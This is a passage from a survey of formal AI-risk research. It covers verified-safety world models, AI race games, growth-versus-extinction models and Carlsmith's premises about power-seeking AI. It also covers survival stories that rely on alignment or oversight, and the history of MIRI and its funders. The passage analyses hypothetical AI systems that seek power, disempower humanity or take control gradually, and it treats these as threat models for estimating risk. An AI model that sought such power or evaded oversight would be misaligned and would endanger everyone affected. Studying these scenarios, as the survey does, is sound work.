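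The obvious objection to the proposal is that the world model and the specification are the hard part. Verification in this example takes one line of arithmetic, and any failure would come from the world model or the specification. For an AI system that gives medical advice or runs a company, developers would have to define harm precisely and model how people would respond to its actions. Cohen's complaint that nobody can write a perfect model of the real world applies here too. A very capable system might also find ways of affecting the world that its modellers never thought of.

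Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model needs only enough detail for the specification and the setting in which people use the system, and that developers who are unsure which model is right can use several. This is a good answer for systems with a narrow job, such as the vehicle, but it is less reassuring for a general-purpose system, because the model still has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification.

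The specification may be easier to write than a full objective, since it only has to rule out unacceptable outcomes, not rank the rest. But a system that meets the specification may still be maximising an incomplete proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result then applies to anything that both the proxy and the specification leave out.

One approach is to have the system learn the world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for agents that learn to predict their environment while building a symbolic version of it that a verifier can analyse. It cites early evidence that this is feasible, including a learning method that guarantees safe improvements to an agent's policy and world models whose simplifications have a measurable error. Measuring this error could give developers of the delivery vehicle some warning that their model of its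 brakes was unreliable.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched a programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024 to develop Dalrymple's approach, but nobody appears to have produced a guarantee of this kind for a leading general-purpose model yet. Even with a better world model, developers would still face the problem of writing the specification.

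## Models of AI races, extinction probabilities and the trade-off with growth

Safety measures usually take time, and a developer with rivals may decide that it doesn't have time for them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; final version in *AI and Society*, 2016) models this problem as a small mathematical game. Economists have since asked how large a risk of extinction a society should accept for faster growth, and philosophers have tried to estimate how large the risk is.

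### Why racing teams cut corners

In the race model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, $c - s$, finishes first. Its AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets a utility of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1 - e$ if a rival's AI works. The enmity between teams, $e$, ranges from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

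A high $\mu$ means talent and resources matter much more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and that all teams choose the same $s$. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $se$ more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the team gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But it already had a $1/n$ chance of winning, and that win is now riskier, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The gain and the cost balance at

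$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at complete safety if this exceeds 1. With five teams, full enmity and a $\mu$ of 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the race ends in disaster 60% of the time. With two teams it never does.

If each team knows only its own capability $x$, it chooses $s = x/(en - e + 1)$, again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the largest risks.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the leader's advantage over the runner-up, $\Delta$, matters. To overtake a leader with safety $s$, the runner-up would have to reduce its own safety below $s - \Delta$, so its expected utility would be at most $s - \Delta$. If it lets the leader win, its expected utility is $(1-e)s$. The runner-up therefore stops competing once $s$ falls to $\Delta/e$, and the leader chooses that safety level. At full enmity ($e = 1$), a leader who is ahead by 0.3 accepts a 70% chance of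 disaster.

The formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity $e$ | $\mu$ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 0% | 2% | 12% |
| 5 | 1 | 8 | 0% | 1.6% | 27% |

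In this model, the race is at least as safe when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities as when they know something. A team that knows nothing assumes it has an average chance of winning, so it has something to lose by being careless. A team that learns it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a leader that learns its rival is close behind has to take risks too to stay ahead.

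Beyond that, the effect of information varies. When enmity and $\mu$ are both low, as in the fourth row, it is safer for teams to know every team's capability than only their own. Adding teams usually increases the risk, but the last two rows show an exception. If teams know only their own capability and $\mu$ is high, only weak teams cut corners, and the winner is less likely to be weak among five teams than among two.

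The result concerns information about capability and is not a general case for secrecy. The model assumes that teams already know exactly how much each precaution reduces the risk, so it gives no reason to keep safety research secret. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach the agreements that could take the teams out of the equilibrium altogether. In their model, teams choose only once. In a later model, *To Regulate or Not* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues let teams choose repeatedly and include some that take precautions only as long as their rival does. A team can follow that rule only if it can observe what its rival is doing, so information about conduct may help even where information about capability hurts.

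Complete ignorance may not be possible anyway. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 came close to it, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Such ignorance is harder to maintain now that companies publish test scores with each new model. Armstrong and colleagues also make suggestions that don't depend on ignorance: merging teams, sharing technology, agreeing on common aims, and directing research towards approaches in which cutting corners saves little time.

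### How much risk growth could justify

In the race model, teams pursuing their own interests put everyone at risk of disaster. The economist Charles Jones, whose equation for research underlies many models of self-improvement, instead asked what a planner who cared about everyone should do in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024). In his model, AI makes consumption grow much faster, as in the models of explosive growth, but it also brings a one-time probability $\delta$ that everyone dies.

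The answer depends on how much people value extra consumption once they are already well off. For most cases Jones uses a standard utility function,

$$u(c) = \bar u + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $c$ is a person's consumption and $\gamma$ is risk aversion. A higher $\gamma$ means that each further gain in consumption adds less. Being dead has a utility of 0. Jones sets the constant $\bar u$ so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, since Americans consume about $40,000 a year each and a typical estimate for the value of a year of life is $250,000.

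If $\gamma$ is 2 and today's consumption is set to 1, $\bar u$ is 7 and the utility function is $7 - 1/c$. Someone alive today has a utility of 6 a year. Doubling her consumption raises this to 6.5, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7.

To compare futures, Jones adds up utility over time at an effective discount rate of 2%, half of which comes from a 1% annual death rate. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year, and with AI by 10%. The totals are

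$$\frac{7}{0.02} - \frac{1}{0.02+0.02} = 325 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{7}{0.02} - \frac{1}{0.02+0.10} \approx 341.7.$$

Using AI is worthwhile only if $(1-\delta) \times 341.7$ exceeds 325, so the highest acceptable risk $\delta$ is about 4.9%. Jones reports cut-offs for several cases, including a singularity that immediately makes consumption infinite.

| Risk aversion $\gamma$ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
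|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

The top row is close to logarithmic utility, which has no upper limit. When $\gamma$ is exactly 1, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers values above 1, as many economists do. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the same weakness using a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. An unarmed mugger promises to repay his victim with a fortune, and the victim's expected gain from handing over the wallet looks positive even though the promise is almost certainly false. Putting an upper limit on utility is one way to block this reasoning.

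Lower mortality changes the answer because it prevents the same loss that extinction causes. If AI halves the death rate to 0.5% a year, life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 years and the effective discount rate falls to 1.5%. With 10% growth and a $\gamma$ of 2, the total becomes

$$\frac{7}{0.015} - \frac{1}{0.015+0.10} \approx 458,$$

and the acceptable risk rises to 29%. Most of the increase has nothing to do with wealth. A constant yearly utility is worth a third more at a discount rate of 1.5% than at 2%, which is enough by itself to justify a 25% risk.

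Caring more about distant generations can make someone either more or less cautious, depending on whether AI lowers mortality. In the singularity case with a $\gamma$ of 2, lowering the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points reduces the cut-off from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality stays the same. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the cut-off from 30% to 91%, because later generations would also live longer.

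This result depends on some debatable assumptions. Jones treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same chance of dying. Many people think extinction is much worse. He also leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until AI is less dangerous. If a ten-year delay would remove most of the risk, people could have nearly all the medical benefits at much lower risk, although those who died during the delay would miss them.

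In the forum post *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024), Tom Houlden extended the model in Jones's article to decisions about pausing. He later found that his code had mistakenly returned the best pause near its starting point instead of the best one overall. In the corrected version, pausing is optimal in some cases where the original had found that it wasn't.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied delay more directly in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). As Jones summarises their result, delaying a technology with large harms and benefits can be best if the harms are partly irreversible. In their model, society learns about the risks over time, and the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually.

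A two-period example shows why. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 in each period but has a 20% chance of also doing 70 units of harm, and research will reveal after one period whether it is harmful. If the harm is permanent once people adopt AI, adopting now is worth $20 - 0.2 \times 70 = 6$. Waiting is worth $0.8 \times 10 = 8$, because society then adopts AI only if it is harmless. Adopting now passes an ordinary cost-benefit test but is still worse than waiting. If instead half the harm comes in each period, and people can avoid the second half by withdrawing AI, adopting now is worth $10 - 0.2 \times 35 + 0.8 \times 10 = 11$, more than the 8 from waiting. So the case for delay is strongest for irreversible harms such as extinction, provided that society learns something in the meantime.

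Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) points out that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. Removing a 1% risk of death would then be worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The $100,000 is the value of eliminating the 1% risk entirely, and any actual programme might reduce it only slightly.

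### Carlsmith's six premises

Jones's cut-offs are useful only to someone with a view about the actual risk. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the report in which Carlsmith defended instrumental convergence, also contains the best-known attempt to calculate it. It concerns systems that are better than the best humans at some powerful task, such as scientific research or military strategy, make plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. The argument is that by 2070:

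1. developers will be able to build such systems at an affordable cost (65%);
2. they will have strong incentives to do so (80%);
3. it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%);
4. some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%);
5. this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%);
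6. that loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises, and their product is

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05.$$

Carlsmith described this as a highly unstable, subjective estimate when he released the report in 2021. In May 2022 he added that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. A moderate change of mind can double the product, such as raising the probabilities of premises 3 and 5 from 40% to 57% each.

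People who put their own numbers into the argument can easily forget the condition attached to each step. Suppose someone thinks that controlling AI is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it's easy, premises 3 and 5 each have a 10% chance of being true, and if it's hard, they each have a 70% chance. Taken separately, each premise has a probability of 40%, and multiplying the two gives 16%. But the probability that both are true is

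$$\tfrac12(0.1 \times 0.1) + \tfrac12(0.7 \times 0.7) = 0.25.$$

If premise 3 turns out to be true, control is probably hard, so the probability of premise 5 should rise from 40% to 62.5%. Keeping it at 40% would underestimate the risk by more than a third.

Critics have also argued that long chains of premises produce low answers almost automatically, because people are reluctant to assign a probability close to 100% to any step. In the forum discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), Carlsmith accepted this concern but replied that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things have to be true, which might produce an answer that is too high. He added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises, and also in terms of how it could be false. This is a sensible check, since an estimate that changes a lot when someone merges two steps was probably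 not a considered judgement.

The Alignment Newsletter called the 5% a lower bound because AI systems might also cause a catastrophe that doesn't fit all six premises, for example by gaining control gradually and legally, without first doing a trillion dollars of damage. According to a commenter on the draft, Carlsmith would add only a percentage point or two for such cases. The commenter thought it far too confident to still put the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 95%.

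*Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* raises the related objection that the premises make safety look like the default, because each one is another thing that has to go wrong. The review suggests asking instead how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, which might require many things to go right.

### Starting from survival

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways in which humanity could survive. They describe four:

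- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** people ban the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable the systems that would destroy humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the risk is again a product of conditional probabilities. Cappelen and colleagues work through the opinions of several imaginary people.

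| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Someone who puts each chance of survival between 5% and 25% gets a risk of between 32% and 81%. (The paper gives the lower figure as 24%, which would be the answer for five safeguards.)

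Cappelen and colleagues argue that each survival story faces serious difficulties. For instance, a ban would have to hold worldwide for a very long time, although every country would gain by breaking it. They conclude that the risk is at least 5% and that anyone who disagrees needs to be very confident in particular stories. If the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving humanity, the risk will exceed 5% unless alignment and oversight have at least a 75% chance of saving it when the plateaus fail.

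But a 75% chance that at least one of two safeguards works requires only a 50% chance for each. Someone who gives all four a 53% chance gets a total risk just below 5%, and few people would call that overconfident. The case for a substantial risk therefore depends on the specific difficulties with each story. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) disputes one of these difficulties, arguing that Cappelen and colleagues fail to show that powerful AI systems would engage in destructive conflict with people. They replied that countries with conflicting goals often avoid war because each can hurt the other, and that people may have no way to deter a vastly more powerful AI.

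The list of survival stories may also be incomplete. The philosopher Leonard Dung pointed out that well-behaved AI systems might restrain the dangerous ones, so the method gives only an upper bound on the risk. Cappelen and colleagues agreed in principle but doubted they had missed much. They compared the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away. Such a list won't be complete, but it would be strange if the real reason were usually one that wasn't on it.

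Vredenburgh's commentary, *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, raises a problem that could push the estimate the other way. AI might gradually weaken the economy, the military and other institutions until a shock brought them down together, as in a financial crisis. No single system would have to be extremely powerful, so a technical plateau might not prevent the collapse. Cappelen and colleagues replied that a future in which weak AI systems cause extinction over hundreds of years wouldn't count as a technical plateau. This reply keeps the model consistent, but anyone who takes gradual collapse seriously must then give the plateau a lower probability.

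### The same opinion in different models

Carlsmith's method and the survival stories have the same mathematical form, because the failure of any of his premises is a way to survive. The important differences are in what they count and how they phrase the questions. Carlsmith covers the period to 2070 and catastrophes caused by AI systems seeking power. Cappelen and his co-authors consider a few thousand years, and they include misuse by terrorists and futures in which people survive without meaningful control over their lives. Their estimates of the risk should therefore be higher than his, even if they agree with him about the risks he covers.

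The phrasing can matter even more. Suppose that someone has no firm opinion and answers 50% to every question.

| Question at each step | Number of steps | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Will this further thing go wrong, as catastrophe requires? | 6 | 1.6% |
| Will this safeguard fail, if the others have? | 4 | 6.25% |
| Will this further thing go right, as survival requires? | 4 | 93.75% |

A consistent person would reach the same total from each set of questions by adjusting her answers, as long as the questions covered the same outcomes. But people tend to give middling answers when they are unsure, so whoever chooses the steps partly determines the result. An answer of 50% that comes from knowing nothing about a step should get little weight in any of these models.

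### Fault trees and software models

A fault tree avoids some of these problems because it can combine several routes to the same disaster. Engineers use fault trees to study how power stations or aircraft might fail. The disaster is at the top, with its possible causes on branches below. An "and" gate means that all the causes beneath it must occur, so their conditional probabilities multiply. An "or" gate means that any one is enough. If two independent routes have probabilities of 10% and 20%, the probability that at least one occurs is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8$, or 28%. If a last safeguard must also fail, and fails half the time, the risk is 14%.

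Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum applied the method to AI in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (2017). They focused on AI that becomes superintelligent through recursive self-improvement, took the structure of their tree from earlier writing, and added points at which people could intervene. Such a tree can show which safeguards protect against several routes to catastrophe. But there is no record of past failures from which to estimate probabilities for superintelligent machines, as there is for engineering parts such as valves.

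Members of the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model in Analytica, a program that represents calculations as diagrams. Users can enter their own probabilities and see how the result changes. If they enter a range instead of a single number, the program carries the uncertainty through to the result. The model has a separate layer for disagreement between experts, which is unusually large on this subject. One expert might give a step in the argument 15% and another 80%.

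The result depends on how the program combines such experts' answers. If each of these two experts gives the same answer for two successive steps, their average for each step is 47.5%, and multiplying the averages gives 23%. Multiplying each expert's own answers and then averaging the two products gives 33%. The second calculation is better if the experts disagree about something that affects both steps, such as how hard AI is to control.

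Building the model also exposed gaps in the argument. Participants in a workshop on it noted that premise 3 could be true even if some developers built safe systems. Those systems might help defend people, so the probability for premise 4 has to average over worlds with and without them. Some participants wanted to split premise 3 into one part on how hard safe systems are to build and another on whether anyone builds unsafe ones. They also thought a trillion dollars of damage was an unnatural halfway point for a quiet takeover.

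Very few of the inputs to these models come from data. Armstrong and colleagues use none. They vary enmity and the importance of capability, which are both unmeasured, to see how the results change. Jones uses real figures for growth, mortality and the value people place on their lives, but he assumes AI's effects on growth and mortality. In a simpler version of his model he also needs an annual risk of extinction, and he tries 1% and 2%, values he calls "completely made up". With 10% growth and logarithmic utility, the best policy is to use AI for 40 years and accept a total risk of about a third if the annual risk is 1%, but to stop immediately if it is 2%.

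Carlsmith's probabilities and those in the survival stories are all judgements, but evidence can inform some of them more than others. Trends in computing and test results are evidence about whether developers will be able to build powerful systems, as experiments on current models are about whether those systems will seek power. For steps that depend on how governments would respond, the closest substitutes for such evidence are war games and surveys of experts, which also collect judgements.

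## The researchers, institutions and funders behind the formal work

Most formal work on AI risk comes from mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and economists. Mathematicians and computer scientists have studied idealised agents since the early 2000s. Philosophers joined them within a few years, but few economists worked on AI risk until recently. Small institutes funded by a few large donors did much of the early work, and several of these institutes have since closed or changed direction.

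| Group | Formal work | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Shutdown, resource extraction, programs that reason about themselves | Mainly public advocacy |
| Marcus Hutter's circle | Ideal learning agents, reward tampering | Continuing, partly at Google DeepMind |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | Off-switch games, incomplete objectives | Continuing |
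| Google DeepMind | Interruptible learning, goals of trained agents | Continuing, alongside far more experimental work |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | AI races, utility indifference | Closed in 2024 |
| Global Priorities Institute, Oxford | Objections to explosive growth, shutdown theorems | Closed in 2025 |
| University economists | Growth, extinction risk, the value of delay | Growing |
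| Epoch AI | Growth models, data on computing and capabilities | Continuing, mainly with data |
| Forethought | Conditions for a software intelligence explosion | Continuing |
| METR and the Elasticity Institute | Feedback loops in AI research | Continuing |
| GovAI | AI races, automation of research tasks | Continuing |

### Agent theory

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, looked for mathematical descriptions of agents that would stay reliable however capable they became. Soares, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein worked there when they wrote the 2015 paper on corrigibility, and their co-author Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. Burden describes a later MIRI programme, embedded agency, as an attempt to build a rigorous theory of how an AI system relates to its real-world environment. The earlier theorem on resource extraction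 did not address that problem because its model placed the agent outside its world.

In 2000 Hutter defined AIXI, a perfect agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate and chooses the action with the best expected result. No real computer could run it, but theorists can prove how it would behave. Shane Legg took his doctorate with Hutter and co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Jan Leike and Tom Everitt later studied with Hutter at the Australian National University, and Hutter joined DeepMind in 2019. His 2022 paper with Cohen and Osborne on agents that tamper with their reward belongs to the same tradition.

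Part of this field therefore moved to DeepMind. Laurent Orseau, a researcher there, wrote the paper on interruptible agents with Armstrong, and the Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016* reports that more than a hundred media articles mentioned it. Krakovna and Kramar wrote their paper on trained agents at DeepMind, and Turner joined the company after proving his theorems on power. DeepMind's researchers still prove general results. In 2025, a team there showed that any agent able to pursue a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment.

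The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016, with Open Philanthropy as its main early funder. Its central idea, that a machine should be uncertain about what people want, is the starting point of the off-switch game. Hadfield-Menell developed the game there as a doctoral student and now teaches at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 2024, the centre's researchers extended the game to the case where the robot has private information.

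### Philosophy after two closures

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. Besides the race model, it supported technical work of a kind unusual in philosophy departments. In 2016, Leike, then a research associate at the institute, and two MIRI researchers presented a solution to the old game theory problem of whether agents who are learning about each other can include the truth among their hypotheses.

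Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped the Future of Humanity Institute from hiring and raising money in 2020, and the institute closed in April 2024. It did not lack willing donors, as Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions* reproduces the record of an Open Philanthropy grant of $939,263 for doctoral positions alone. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) cites the closure as an example of how vulnerable university centres are to institutional politics.

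The Global Priorities Institute, also at Oxford, opened in 2018 to bring philosophers and economists together. It published early versions of Thorstad's argument against the singularity hypothesis and Thornley's work on shutdown, and Tarsney worked there too. The institute closed in 2025 and no comparable one has replaced it, but philosophers have continued this kind of work in ordinary university departments. Thorstad teaches at Vanderbilt University, Gallow at the University of Southern California, and Cappelen and Goldstein at the University of Hong Kong.

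The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, paid about a dozen philosophers, including Gallow, Goldstein, Thornley and Sharadin, to spend much of 2023 on AI risk. The fellowship helped several of them enter the subject. Not all of the fellows ended up defending the funder's view, as Gallow and Sharadin both came to doubt parts of the argument from instrumental convergence.

### Economists arrive late

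Economists had most of the tools they needed long before they applied them to this subject. Jones, for instance, published his equation for research in 1995. In 2022, Naudé collected complaints about the delay. Phil Trammell and Anton Korinek had found in 2020 that economists writing about AI were concerned mainly with jobs, and that the risk of an AI-induced catastrophe had received "little direct attention". Nordhaus found much about robots in modern macroeconomics but very little about a singularity, and Joshua Gans noted that the problem of giving machines the right values had been neglected.

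Naudé considered both a singularity and existential risk from AI to be science fiction. He still wanted economists to work on them, partly because he thought philosophers associated with longtermism were damaging the subject's credibility. Longtermism is the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority.

The gap has narrowed since then. In July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) announced a statement on preparing for AI's economic effects, which more than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed. Guggenheim (2026), reporting on the statement in *AI & Tech Brief*, quoted Acemoglu, a noted sceptic about AI and productivity, as saying that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade. Concern about disruption brings people into the subject who know how to build and criticise growth models, though it doesn't imply belief in an intelligence explosion.

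Specialist institutes do much of the work that takes place outside university economics departments and AI companies. Epoch AI, founded in 2022, supplies much of the data that modellers use. Erdil and Besiroglu wrote their paper on explosive growth there, then left in 2025 to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. Davidson moved to Forethought from Open Philanthropy, where he wrote his 2023 report. In its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), Forethought asked for $3.9 million, partly for work on AI-enabled coups and the governance of space. It expected its existing funding to last until mid-December 2026 on its baseline budget.

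GovAI began as a programme inside the Future of Humanity Institute and became independent in 2021, three years before the institute closed. Its researchers published a model of international races in 2022. It also released the October 2026 preprint by Karthik Tadepalli (not Prasad Tadepalli, Turner's co-author). Open Philanthropy paid for some of this growth too. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2020)* lists $450,000 for GovAI, and its *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research (2020)* lists $550,688 for a project under Neil Thompson on how better algorithms affect growth. Thompson later co-wrote the 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues on algorithmic progress in large and small models.

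### Open Philanthropy's 2016 assessment of MIRI

Funders without a background in this mathematics had trouble judging it. In 2016, Open Philanthropy arranged an unusually thorough review of five papers and results that MIRI considered among its best from the previous 18 months. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. For example, a program might need to estimate the probability that a certain digit of π is 7 before computing it. The fifth was about programs that reason reliably about programs like themselves.

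Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisers. Two of them read each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. The remaining result, logical induction, had no written version yet, so Christiano and the programme officer Daniel Dewey reviewed it from a presentation. Dewey spent about 100 hours on MIRI's research agenda as a whole. Finally, the staff and advisers met for a day to compare their impressions.

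The first of their two questions was how relevant the agenda was to reducing the risks of advanced AI. The advisers generally did not think that solving its problems would be crucial, and they strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy described its low view of the agenda's potential as tentative, and some advisers thought that versions of the approach could be very valuable.

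Open Philanthropy also considered how much progress MIRI had made. Its internal and external reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The paper on self-reasoning programs was a clear exception, and one of the papers on logical uncertainty got very mixed reviews. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

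MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for. The selection also favoured papers by newer staff at the request of Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know what additional researchers might contribute. So the comparison with a student did not cover all of MIRI's work.

The advisers weren't neutral about research strategy either. All four had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper from earlier in 2016 that proposed studying safety through practical problems in machine learning. Their judgement about deep learning looks good in hindsight, since today's leading systems all use it. But Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic of them about MIRI.

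Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, after considering a two-year grant of $1.5 million a year. It gave weight to MIRI's early work in drawing attention to the problem of giving AI the right values, and to the chance that its own technical assessment was wrong. It also worried about MIRI's limited contact with mainstream academia and its undiplomatic way of communicating, which it thought had discouraged some AI researchers from taking an interest in the subject.

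Open Philanthropy decided on its next grant to MIRI sooner than planned. In 2017 it awarded $3.75 million over three years, largely because a highly regarded machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction, which no outside academic had reviewed in 2016. The funder remained sceptical of MIRI's research overall but became more confident that it had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

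Open Philanthropy wrote less about the mathematics when explaining its later grants. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records another $2,652,500, and Open Philanthropy added $7,703,750 in 2020. Both times it saw much the same advantages and drawbacks as before, and a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. The four grants total about $14.6 million. MIRI calculated that Open Philanthropy's money would cover roughly 60% of MIRI's predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. Part of the 2020 grant came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX.

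### MIRI's move from mathematics to advocacy

MIRI had changed direction several times before. According to MIRI (2024), Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. Yudkowsky had assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, but he decided he was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making AI safe. From about 2006 to 2012 it concentrated on building communities interested in existential risk. It took its current name and began full-time technical research in 2013.

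MIRI's most mathematical period was fairly short. In 2017 the institute shifted its main effort to a new programme that involved much more engineering. In December 2020, Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their focus. The institute supported its older mathematical work on a smaller scale while it looked for a better plan.

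MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) names broad public communication and policy change as the institute's new top priority, with the aim of an international agreement to halt frontier AI development. MIRI's leaders chose this strategy because they had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the technical problem in time. In a late 2023 poll, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until artificial general intelligence. The leaders had also become more hopeful about governments, because politicians and the public took the risk of extinction more seriously after the release of ChatGPT than the leaders had expected.

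The decision was not unanimous. Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, argued that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the long run, and that MIRI could use its experience with agent theory to produce frameworks for regulators.

MIRI parted with its agent foundations team in 2024. It had considered keeping the team as an independent group under its legal and financial umbrella, but decided against it (MIRI, 2024). In the comments on the announcement, one reader asked what the time gained by a pause in AI development would be for, if not this sort of research. A MIRI employee answered that the institute still sponsored some alignment work, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. A network called AFFINE applied for funding on behalf of several former MIRI members, but received relatively little. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, one departing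 researcher wrote that he would probably continue to study when a self-modifying agent will preserve its safety properties.

By the end of 2025, MIRI (2025) had about seven people working full-time on communications and a technical governance team, and supported only a small amount of technical alignment research. Its projected 2026 budget included $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, most of it on governance. Soares and Yudkowsky had just published a bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The shift away from technical alignment research may have made fundraising harder. MIRI aimed to raise $6 million that winter and received $3.4 million, including a $1.6 million match from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It now publishes policy memos and runs a news channel called AI StopWatch.

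People still dispute whether MIRI's mathematical years were worthwhile. In a forum discussion of the fundraiser, a MIRI employee called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. This is partly right, since researchers elsewhere still start from the 2015 paper's definition of corrigibility. But MIRI's purpose was to make AI systems safer, which is different from influencing later papers.

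### A small circle

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the September 2026 paper that calibrates the feedback loop, is an example of how closely today's researchers are connected. Cunningham and eight co-authors come from eight universities and research organisations, but all nine are also affiliated with the Elasticity Institute. METR gave the project money and administrative support, and Constellation, a Berkeley non-profit, hosted it. One of the Constellation Institute's stated strategies is to help new organisations start.

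| Person | Role in the paper | Connection to its sources |
|---|---|---|
| Basil Halperin | Author | Co-wrote the network theory on which it builds |
| Thomas Houlden, Anton Korinek | Commenters | Co-wrote the same network theory |
| Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu | Authors | Wrote the study of compute bottlenecks it reviews |
| Phil Trammell | Author | Works partly at Epoch AI, which compiles its capability index |
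| Anson Ho | Commenter | Led the work on that index |
| Thomas Kwa | Commenter | Works at METR, as Cunningham and Whitfill do |

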